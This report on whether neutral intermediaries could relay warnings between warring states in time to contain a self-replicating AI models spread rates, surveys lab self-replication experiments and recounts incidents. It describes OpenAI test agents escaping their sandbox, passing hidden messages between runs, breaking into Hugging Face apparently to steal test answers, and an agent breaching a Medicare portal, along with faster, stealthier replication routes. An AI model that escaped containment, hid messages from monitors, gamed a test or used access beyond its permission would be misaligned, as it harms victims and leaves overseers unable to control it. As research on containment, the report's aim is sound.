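# Can neutral intermediaries warn warring states fast enough to contain a self-replicating AI?

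## Why enemies might have to warn each other, and what has to happen in time

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any government. If it can copy itself between computers, national borders do little to contain it, and the states it has spread to may need each other's help to remove it. Governments usually handle a shared danger by talking, but two governments at war may be able to talk only through a neutral third party, which takes time.

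Suppose state A is at war with state B. Each has closed its embassy in the other's capital, and they have no hotline. Engineers in A find an AI system running on servers where nobody installed it. They learn from the logs that it arrived from another machine and has since copied itself to a few dozen more, some of them in B. A can remove the copies from its own machines but not from B's, and B may not know it has any. Only a neutral country's diplomats can carry a message between the two states, and they have access to both capitals but no particular knowledge of AI.

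Nothing like this has ever happened. Each part of it, though, has a name and some literature behind it.

The engineers have found an AI system self-replicating, which means installing a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. A working copy includes the model weights, a very large file of numbers that training produces and the system needs to run. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He also notes that a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A hop is one completed replication from one computer to the next, and the doubling time is how long the number of running copies takes to double.

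An intermediary is a third state or body that carries messages between two states that do not talk directly. A protecting power is a type of intermediary, a neutral state formally appointed to represent one state's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations, as Switzerland has long done for the United States in Iran. The relay is the passage of a message from one government to the other through an intermediary.

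### Why cleaning one country is not enough

Each copy of the AI can start new ones. Suppose two states, A and B, are at war, and A removes every copy on its territory. If one copy still runs in B, and any path remains from B's machines to A's, it can spread back to A, which then has to start again. B faces the same risk from copies in A. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that AI deployments that cross borders create hazards a single actor can hardly manage. A self-replicating system is even harder to manage, because it can return to places that have already removed it.

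*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a similar trap. It distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which eliminates it. It warns that defenders who lift containment measures too early will have to start again, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on consumer devices and spread from them once the restrictions ease. For A, every copy left in B is also a source from which the system could spread again, and those copies are already active.

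A has two options that don't require B's help. It could cut its networks off from the outside world for as long as copies run in B, which would be hard for a country at war that needs its suppliers and allies. Or it could reach into B and destroy the copies itself. Gruetzemacher writes that a system entrenched around the world calls for "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A state at war is already violating its enemy's sovereignty, so the second option may look less shocking than it would in peacetime. But A would have to find the copies from outside, on B's civilian machines, and B would see an enemy breaking into its data centres or bombing them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, leaves open how escalatory an attack on an adversary's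 AI infrastructure would be. Asking B to search its own machines is easier and less risky than either option, if B listens.

The war also makes B's share of the work harder. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) name three ways fighting can hinder people trying to catch a loss of control early. Reliable information about a conflict zone may not get out. Anyone who notices a problem may be unable to trace it to an AI. Even if they trace it, there may be nobody with the uncontested authority, or the physical access, to inspect the system and switch it off. Kempkey et al. call these concerns the most speculative part of their argument, and add that satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public sources could make conflict zones easier to observe. The concern about access seems the most solid of the three, because better satellites wouldn't address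 it.

### The response chain

Six things have to happen before a warning from A leads someone in B to shut down a copy. Together they make up the response chain.

1. Detect. The clock starts with the first hop, whether or not anybody notices, and this stage lasts until someone in A recognises that an AI is copying itself. That someone may work for a company. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so a company could know well before its government does.
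2. Attribute. A establishes who or what is behind the intrusion. In wartime the obvious suspect is B. Generous and colleagues count a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor, one that existing defence planning does not cover, and they warn that AI could make some attacks impossible to trace with confidence.
3. Decide to warn. A's leadership agrees to tell an enemy about a weakness in its own networks, and perhaps to reveal how it knows what is running on the enemy's.
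4. Relay. The intermediary carries the message.
5. Verify and decide. B's specialists check the claim and B's leadership chooses what to do. A request from an enemy to switch off data centres is also what a deception would look like, so B has good reason to be slow.
6. Act. Operators in B find the copies and shut them down, while A does the same at home.

Ordinary incident response has fewer steps. Gruetzemacher reduces the existing work on loss of control to detection, verification, response and recovery, and says he leaves out geopolitics. Deciding to warn, relaying the warning and waiting while B checks it are needed only because a second government has to take part.

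All this has to happen within the containment window, while the copies are still few enough for defenders to find and shut down. Gruetzemacher describes a similar "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers and networks that defenders can identify, and has not yet built itself any backup. He also describes a more dispersed threat, a swarm of unsophisticated systems. The swarm is very hard to eradicate because it is spread over cloud servers and household devices.

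Defenders who miss the window can still act, but only with far more disruptive measures. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures disrupts at most a single data centre. The next includes network shutdowns and denying the system computing power across whole regions. The most severe is to cut electricity and production, which he expects would affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He suspects that the step from the first class to the second is abrupt, because an incident too big for one data centre is unlikely to stop at two or three, though he offers no measurements to support this judgement. If he is right, the window closes quickly and with little warning.

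The test for any way of warning an enemy is then a simple inequality:

detect + attribute + decide to warn + relay + verify and decide + act < containment window

where each term on the left is the time that stage takes. If the copies multiply at a steady rate, the right-hand side has a formula as well. Start from one copy, write *d* for the doubling time and *N* for the largest number of copies that defenders can still find and shut down. The window *W* is

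*W* = *d* × log₂ *N*

Steady doubling is a simplification. Real spread would slow down as suitable machines ran out, and it could speed up if the system got better at breaking in. Under the formula, though, the speed of the spread matters far more than the defenders' capacity. If, to use invented numbers, copies double every six hours and defenders can cope with about 1,000 of them, the window is ten doublings, or 60 hours. Doubling the defenders' capacity to 2,000 copies adds one doubling, or six hours, while halving the doubling time shortens the window by 30 hours.

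Now suppose that each of the six stages takes twelve hours. Each takes only a fifth of the window, but together they take 72 hours, and by then the 1,000 copies have become about 4,000. Even if the intermediary relayed the warning instantly, the total would be 60 hours, which is still too slow because it must be less than 60. An hour's delay at any stage adds an hour to the total, so a government that pays for a faster line to the neutral capital but changes nothing else may still miss the window.

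Adding up the stages gives a cautious estimate of the total time, because it assumes they run one after another when some can overlap. A can begin cleaning domestic systems while the message travels. It can also send a first warning before it has finished attributing the intrusion, though that warning would be vaguer.

Governments could also prepare before a crisis to shorten the other stages. A standing procedure, a written agreement on what triggers a warning, what the warning says and what follows, would reduce argument over whether to warn. Pre-delegated authority lets a named official or system act in set conditions without asking the leadership. A technical liaison, an engineer or analyst whom a government posts permanently to a channel to send, read and check technical evidence, would mainly speed up verification. The obvious way to speed up the relay is an incident channel, a direct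 line between governments reserved for warnings about AI incidents, but A and B have no direct line. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed on such a channel in September 2026.

### What the message is for

How fast the relay has to be depends on what A wants to say.

The message "This is not our attack" has the earliest deadline, which is set by B's retaliation rather than by the containment window. B's engineers may find the AI, trace it to an address in A and take it for a weapon, so the message has to arrive before B strikes back. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, gives a peacetime version: an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China's military to know that the system's behavior is unintended. *Confidence-Building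 Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes how such cases could lead to unwanted conflict, because states find it hard to signal their intentions to adversaries when they can't be sure how an algorithm will behave. The message is short, and any diplomat can carry it, but B may not believe it, because a state that had launched the attack would say the same thing. A also has to be sure that the statement is true, which may be difficult because a government at war may run cyber operations that few of its ministers know about.

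The message "Look for this on your networks" can arrive later, as long as enough of the window remains for B to search. It is of little use without technical details, such as digital fingerprints of the files, the addresses involved and a description of how the system gets in, and the intermediary must pass these on accurately. But it requires less trust than either of the other messages, because B can check its own machines and need not reply. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes limiting a channel between the two powers to roughly this kind of factual technical information, with no attribution.

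"Shut this down together" is the hardest message to relay in time. If A and B clear their machines on different days, copies can spread back to whichever side has already finished. The two governments therefore have to agree on a time, which takes three relays instead of one: a proposal, an answer and probably a confirmation. At twelve hours each, these would take 36 of the 60 hours in the example above. Ruhl imagines China learning that another country's AI has begun to amass resources on the world's stock markets and probe critical infrastructure, with perhaps only minutes left for Beijing and Washington to act jointly. A neutral embassy probably could not relay messages that quickly. Gruetzemacher proposes that states negotiate protocols for simultaneous shutdowns beforehand, which would reduce the exchange to a single signal. Even so, each side would want proof that the other had finished,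 and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

A could send the denial within the hour, follow it with the technical details when its engineers have them, and propose a joint shutdown only if B's reply is encouraging.

### What evidence there is

No published work appears to deal directly with wartime warnings, sent through a neutral state, about an AI, though several come close. Barnett concludes that a direct military conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomatic engagement infeasible, but he does not discuss what messages a third government might carry between them. Kempkey and colleagues connect war with loss of control but do not discuss messages between the warring sides. Elmgren and Koh plan for rivals at peace who can open a direct line. So does *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Elmgren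 and Sarah Godek, in which notification procedures would grow out of regular meetings. Little has been written even on the broader subject. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

The evidence therefore has to come from each part of the chain separately. Laboratory experiments have timed AI models copying themselves between test machines. The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long people need to notice and understand a system that has escaped its limits. Kempkey and colleagues cite the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a recent case of lost control. In diplomatic history, intermediaries have passed messages between enemies about prisoners,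 threats and ceasefires, but never about software.

Plans for AI emergencies can borrow from older arrangements. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the regimes for nuclear accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks all rest on a prior commitment to notify, compatible procedures, and standing forums for comparing information. It also cautions that harm from an AI often lacks the clear boundaries of a reactor accident or an outbreak, and that the older regimes had decades to build trust. Even that long practice did not always produce a network in time. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which draws on work by Chatham House, the networks that responded to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 formed while those crises were under way.

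There is one precedent for cooperation between neighbours with a history of conflict. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an exercise in which Israeli and Jordanian responders coordinated their response to a simulated earthquake, and a companion project that developed a joint written procedure for it. This is encouraging, but Israel and Jordan have had a peace treaty since 1994, and neither would suspect the other of causing an earthquake. Evidence is scarcest for the fifth stage, B's verification, which depends on how long a government at war would take to believe its enemy about what is running on the government's own computers.

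## How fast a self-replicating AI could spread

The containment window depends mainly on the AI's doubling time. Nobody has measured an AI spreading in the wild, so estimates of the doubling time have to come from laboratory tests. The two most useful tests were published in May and June 2026. In the May test, an AI took less than an hour to make each new copy of itself. In the June test, a different AI took about five days to reach half of a small network. In both tests, the target machines had no real defences.

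### The Palisade study

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested whether an AI model could break into another computer and install a complete copy of itself there. In each of over 1,000 trials, the researchers gave the model a single written instruction, the ability to run commands, and a target machine with a weakness they had planted. The model had to find the weakness, get in, copy the weights across, install the software that runs them and start the new copy. A trial counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The success rates exclude trials in which the model refused the task, which is reasonable here because refusals wouldn't slow an AI that was already copying itself.

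Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba did best. It succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%) and needs only one large graphics processor (GPU). The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%). Most of its failures came after the break-in. It gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but often failed to get the copy working.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%). A year earlier, its predecessor Opus 4 had a success rate of 6%. OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% over a similar period. Both companies keep their models' weights on their own servers, so the researchers had Opus copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus installs another model. Qwen would then have carried out any further attacks from the captured machines, with its 19%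 success rate.

Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. To test whether copies could keep spreading on their own, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one and did not intervene again. It made three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, which put copies in all four countries. Each machine it broke into had a different weakness. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop and says that crossing a border was as easy as moving between machines in one region.

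That chain worked, but the other chain tests succeeded less often. When the researchers saved a copy that Qwen3.5-122B had made and launched it against a second target, it succeeded in 9% of runs, and in 6% at a third hop. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the drop may reflect harder targets more than weaker copies. In the variant closest to what a rogue AI would have to do, the AI launched the next attack from each new copy without help from the researchers' software. This succeeded in 2 of 32 runs with one model and 1 of 16 with another, about 6% for each.

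### Doubts about real networks

Air and colleagues list several ways their test was easy. Each target had one simple weakness, and none had the monitoring or filtering that a company would normally run. The targets also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers told the model which machine to attack, so it never had to search for one. The target also needed a GPU with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the internet have. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an AI can both reach and break into.

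Several outside experts were unimpressed. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less alarming result on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a network after every break-in would be conspicuous. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, consultant Jeff Watkins described the work as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion steps. He thinks a model as powerful as Mythos, the Anthropic system known for finding software flaws, currently needs too much hardware to copy itself. He worries more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting alone, though who started the copies would make little difference to a government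 trying to contain them.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, takes the opposite view. Landymore quotes him as saying the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

O'Reilly's point about noise applies well to an ordinary office network, but it is weaker where there are GPUs because, as Air and colleagues note, large model transfers are routine there. Most of the other objections concern how often an attempt would succeed and how many machines are within reach. They barely affect the 50-minute figure, which can be combined with different estimates of those two quantities.

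### A growth model

Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 50 minutes and succeeds with probability *p*. After one round, each copy has become 1 + *p* copies on average. Starting from a single copy, the average number after *t* minutes is

copies = (1 + *p*)^(*t*/50)

and the doubling time is

*d* = 50 × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*) minutes.

The table applies this to four values of *p*. The last column shows the containment window under the earlier, invented assumption that defenders can cope with 1,000 copies.

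| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Doubling time | Copies after 6 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | Time to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every attempt works) | 50 minutes | 147 | 21,600 | 467 million | 8 hours |
| 0.81 (Opus 4.6 installing Qwen) | 58 minutes | 72 | 5,100 | 26 million | 10 hours |
| 1/3 (Qwen3.6-27B) | 2 hours | 8 | 63 | 4,000 | 20 hours |
| 0.06 (copies launching the next hop) | 10 hours | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5 | 4 days |

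A response chain of 72 hours, as in the earlier example, would be fast enough only in the bottom row.

Palisade built a public simulator on the same principle. According to The Decoder, it gives 13,000 copies after twelve hours for Opus 4.6, assuming targets never run out. The formula gives the same number if each copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes, which is within the measured range. The researchers call this an upper limit. It is also too high because the copies in the experiment were copies of Qwen, and at Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19%, the doubling time is over three hours.

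The bottom row is the least certain. Three successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 17%, which means a doubling time from 29 hours to under 4 hours. Luck also matters a lot at such low rates. With *p* at 6%, the first copy has nearly a one in five chance of producing no copies in its first day, while a few early successes would put the spread well ahead of the average.

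The formula makes other simplifications. It treats a failed attempt as taking as long as a successful one, although the measured times come from successes. It assumes that every copy is as capable as the first and that nobody removes any. It also sets no limit on the number of targets, though the world does not have 467 million suitable machines.

### When the machines run out

Call the number of machines that the AI can reach, break into and run on *K*. As copies fill these machines, more and more attempts land on one that already has a copy. The standard way to describe this is logistic growth:

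copies = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × (1 + *p*)^(−*t*/50))

With *p* at one third and 1,000 usable machines, the AI has about 59 copies after 12 hours, compared with 63 if the number of machines were unlimited. After 24 hours it has about 800, compared with 4,000 without the limit. After 36 hours almost every machine has a copy and growth has practically stopped, while without the limit there would be 250,000 copies.

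A ceiling on the number of copies, *K*, makes little difference in the first hours, when a warning would do the most good, but it limits how far the AI can eventually spread. If *K* is smaller than the number of copies defenders can handle, they can contain the AI however late they start, so even a slow warning through a neutral embassy is worth sending. If *K* is in the hundreds of thousands, the early growth looks almost the same, but the delay does far more harm.

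Nobody knows the value of *K*. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years. Most have at least 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model they tested on a single GPU. But most of these GPUs are presumably behind defences that current models cannot get through, and many share a server. *K* would be 1,500 to 2,000 if one in 10,000 GPUs were open to attack, and 150,000 to 200,000 if one in 100 were. Both shares are guesses, and the true share would change with each new model and each newly discovered flaw.

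### Why older worms spread faster

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms have been around for decades, and some have spread much faster than anything in the table.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the extreme case. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore and colleagues, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In July 2001, Code Red infections doubled about every 37 minutes and reached some 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

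Slammer spread fast largely because it was small. The program was 376 bytes and fitted in a single network packet. A 100-megabit-per-second line can send roughly 30,000 such packets every second, but it needs more than two and a half hours to send the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B once. A gigabit line could send that model in 16 minutes, and would need over two hours to send a terabyte, the size Barnett gives for the top open models.

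Size explains only part of the time each hop takes. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B is about 54 gigabytes, which a gigabit line moves in about seven minutes, but its hops took nearly an hour. Some of the remaining time goes into installing software, loading the model and working out how to break in. Slammer sent the same packet to random addresses and infected any machine with the flaw, whereas the AI worm that Guan and colleagues built makes hundreds of calls to its language model for each machine it attacks. A language model also needs much better hardware than Slammer did.

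However, an AI is harder to stop than a conventional worm. A worm depends on a fixed set of flaws, so defenders can end its spread by patching them, whereas an AI can look for another route when one is closed. Even patching works only if people do it. WannaCry used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

If a rogue AI spread as fast as Slammer, it would finish spreading before a neutral state could relay a warning. At the Palisade success rates, it would take between most of a working day and most of a week to reach 1,000 copies, so the speed of the relay would matter. The doubling time in the top row of the table, 50 minutes, is not much longer than Code Red's.

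### Other tests of replication

Researchers tested the separate skills needed for self-replication before anyone tested them together. RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running for long periods. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried it on five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they passed many of the components and were improving rapidly. According to Air and colleagues, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 task families. These tests scored each skill separately, so they don't measure how long a full hop takes.

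The skills improved quickly in the institute's later figures. Air and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 for a rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and add that the institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. The Palisade researchers told the models to copy themselves, so their success rates also measure ability, not how likely a model is to start without being told.

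Two other groups tested copying without requiring a break-in. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, disputed OpenAI and Google DeepMind's conclusion that their models posed minimal risk of replicating. Air and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70% of Pan's tests, in which it already had access to the target. The 30% failure rate on this simpler task suggests that break-ins are only part of what limits replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's deployed services. Defenders who removed copies one at a time would create similar conditions.

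The experiment by Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, is the best check on the growth model because it measured spread across a whole network. They built an isolated imitation of a company's network with 33 machines, including Windows and Linux servers and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released an AI-driven worm from one machine and left it alone for a week. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

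On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. It took about five days to reach half the network. Growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day, and then flattened as the easy targets ran out. If the worm had grown exponentially to half the network in the same time, its doubling time would have been around 30 hours, three times as long as the one in the bottom row of the table.

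One possible reason for the straight line is that the copies in each run sent their questions to a shared pool of GPUs, which could handle about ten at a time per run however many copies there were. An AI that captured GPU machines as it spread would add capacity with each one, so its growth could be closer to exponential. But the shared pool also gave the worm more computing power at the start than a single captured machine would have, and Guan and colleagues warn that this may have made their times shorter than a real attacker could achieve.

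Most of these copies also do not meet this report's definition of self-replication, because they were small programs that lacked the model weights and relied on a model running elsewhere. The team tested complete copies separately, on machines with their own GPUs, and 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%) succeeded. Because the small programs can infect devices that cannot run a language model, defenders have more machines to clean. But those devices depend on the captured GPUs to do anything new, so defenders can start with the smaller number of machines that have those GPUs.

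Palisade's model took less than an hour per machine, while the Toronto worm took days to get through a few dozen, because Palisade's model knew which machine to attack and faced a simple weakness. The Toronto worm had to explore a varied network, where only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine worked. Its test was more realistic in that respect but still favored the attacker in others, since every machine had at least one known way in, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm made no attempt to hide.

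Outside reactions were again divided. *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit and considers the result "bigger than Mythos" because a freely available model was enough. O'Reilly told Goldman that real companies' monitoring and authentication could change the outcome dramatically. He thinks the large size of model files helps defenders, but that this advantage will shrink as models get smaller. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems.

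The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes the newest experiment, from October 2026, in which Anthropic tested whether models could spread through badly secured household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Models with under 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. In simplified tests, with some security steps removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish. Anthropic expects small models to complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but it also expects such systems to spread slowly.

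### Faster and slower routes

All these tests involve an AI breaking into one machine after another. Some other routes would be quicker.

A stolen cloud account is probably the most worrying, because whoever holds it can rent many machines at once without breaking into any of them. If a copy found an account that allowed 100 GPU machines, it could become about 100 copies in roughly the time of a single hop. That growth equals 6.6 doublings, which would otherwise take about 13 of the 20 hours in the table at a doubling time of two hours. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use any cloud accounts or access keys it found on captured machines, but say a future worm could use both.

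Each copy could also make several attempts at once. In the Toronto set-up, one GPU answered three to six requests at a time, depending on the type. If a copy could run three attempts in parallel without slowing down, and each had a one-in-three chance of success, it would produce one new copy every 50 minutes on average. The third row of the table would then match the first.

Smaller models would spread faster because they take less time to send and more machines can run them. Air and colleagues note that a high-end consumer graphics card can already handle the two smaller Qwen models they got to replicate. The files don't always have to come from the attacking machine. In some runs the agent found that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, which would look like an ordinary download to an observer.

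An AI that rented computers would spread more slowly than one that hacked into them, because it would have to pay for them. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, described a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, which Air and colleagues summarise as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues put the price of a suitable GPU at one to two dollars an hour, so running 1,000 copies on one GPU each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The AI would have to earn or steal that money, and keep opening accounts with companies that can close them.

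Hiding also slows the spread, though it may help the AI more than speed would. Sending 119 gigabytes over a whole day takes about 11 megabits a second, roughly as much as a few video streams, so O'Reilly's conspicuous transfer becomes much easier to miss. If each copy made one attempt a day and succeeded a third of the time, the number of copies would double about every two and a half days and reach 1,000 after 24 days. A government that noticed on the second day would have about three weeks before then to find the copies, warn its enemy and wait for an answer, compared with one day if it noticed on the 23rd.

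## The time lost before any message is sent

Few organisations would notice an intruder on the second day. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. (The ten days that Air and colleagues cite in their self-replication study come from the 2024 edition and describe 2023.) The median was much longer in 2015, at 146 days, according to Fixed Intel.

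The median dwell time was much longer than the overall figure for spies and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false names, at 122 days. A few intruders went undetected for nearly 400 days by hiding in routers and similar equipment that standard monitoring software doesn't cover. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid, which lowers the overall median. A rogue AI has no ransom to collect, so if it hides at all, its dwell time may be closer to that of the spies. All these figures cover only human attackers who were eventually found.

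### More copies, more chances to notice

A self-replicating AI differs from a spy in one way that helps defenders, which is that every new copy gives somebody else a chance to notice. Suppose that whoever owns a captured machine has a constant chance per day of noticing the copy on it, with even odds of doing so within 14 days. The odds that at least one owner has noticed then reach one half once the copies have run for 14 days between them. That could be one copy for 14 days, 14 copies for one day or 336 copies for an hour. If the copies double steadily, their number at that moment is

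copies at first notice = 1 + (*M* × ln 2) / *d*

where *M* is the median dwell time and *d* the doubling time, both in days. The table uses the doubling times from the growth model and the same invented limit of 1,000 copies.

| Doubling time | First notice, if *M* is 14 days | Time left before 1,000 copies | First notice, if *M* is 122 days | Time left before 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
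| 50 minutes | 7 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 hours | none |
| 2 hours | 14 hours | 6 hours | 20 hours | none |
| 10 hours | 46 hours | 53 hours | 76 hours | 23 hours |
| 2.5 days (one attempt a day) | 6 days | 18 days | 12 days | 12 days |

With fast copying, then, somebody notices within a day, even if each owner is slow. Unfortunately most of the window has gone by then.

These estimates are optimistic. They assume that every copy runs on a different owner's machine, whereas 100 copies on one stolen cloud account have only one owner to notice them. An owner who does notice may see only an ordinary break-in, fix it and tell nobody. Recognising that an AI is copying itself probably requires someone to compare reports from several victims. The first victim to notice may also live in the enemy state. Even in peacetime, only 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's 2025 cases found the first evidence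 themselves.

### Why copying can pass for ordinary work

Companies that work with AI move large model files, run thousands of short jobs and keep their GPUs busy, so a rogue AI's copies might not stand out.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how well such activity can blend in. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's forensic report by the IT firm noze, describes how the AI agents behind the attack never set up their own server. They passed commands and stolen data through public text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Alarms that look for disreputable addresses ignore such sites. The agents also encoded what they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised signals, but nobody put them together during the attack.

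Rogue AI agents may be hardest to detect during a legitimate test of their ability to attack, because the company running the test expects to see attacks. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents escaped.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out through a server that supplied software packages and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it believes they were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

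The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents take administrator control of the package server. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover the takeover and shut the server down. |
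| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt server. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model carried it out. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert comes at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
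| July 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI identifies its own agents. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack much faster than Mandiant's median. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which puts detection at about July 11, the day the agents first got in. OpenAI didn't realise the agents were its own until July 20, which was 12 days after they reached the internet and 23 days after the first alert.

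OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its staff investigated the June 27 alert and found the right test, but saw no reason to stop it. On July 5 they found the takeover, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents in separate runs had been leaving each other messages on the server. Even on July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the tests. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine that theirs was running on.

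As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible from Hugging Face's reply to its request for help. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own clean-up, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

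Neither company had all the evidence, and they could pool it within a day only because they were talking to each other. Two states at war would find that hard to repeat. State A might need to see State B's logs before it could work out what to warn B about.

### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI knew what had happened for about a month before it told the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

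| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 am (June 18 UTC) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the break-in during a review of billions of past runs. |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | Staff see the email in a daily check. |
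| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline at 6 pm. |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in. |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in for up to 55 of those days. It knew for at least the last 29, while it continued investigating. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

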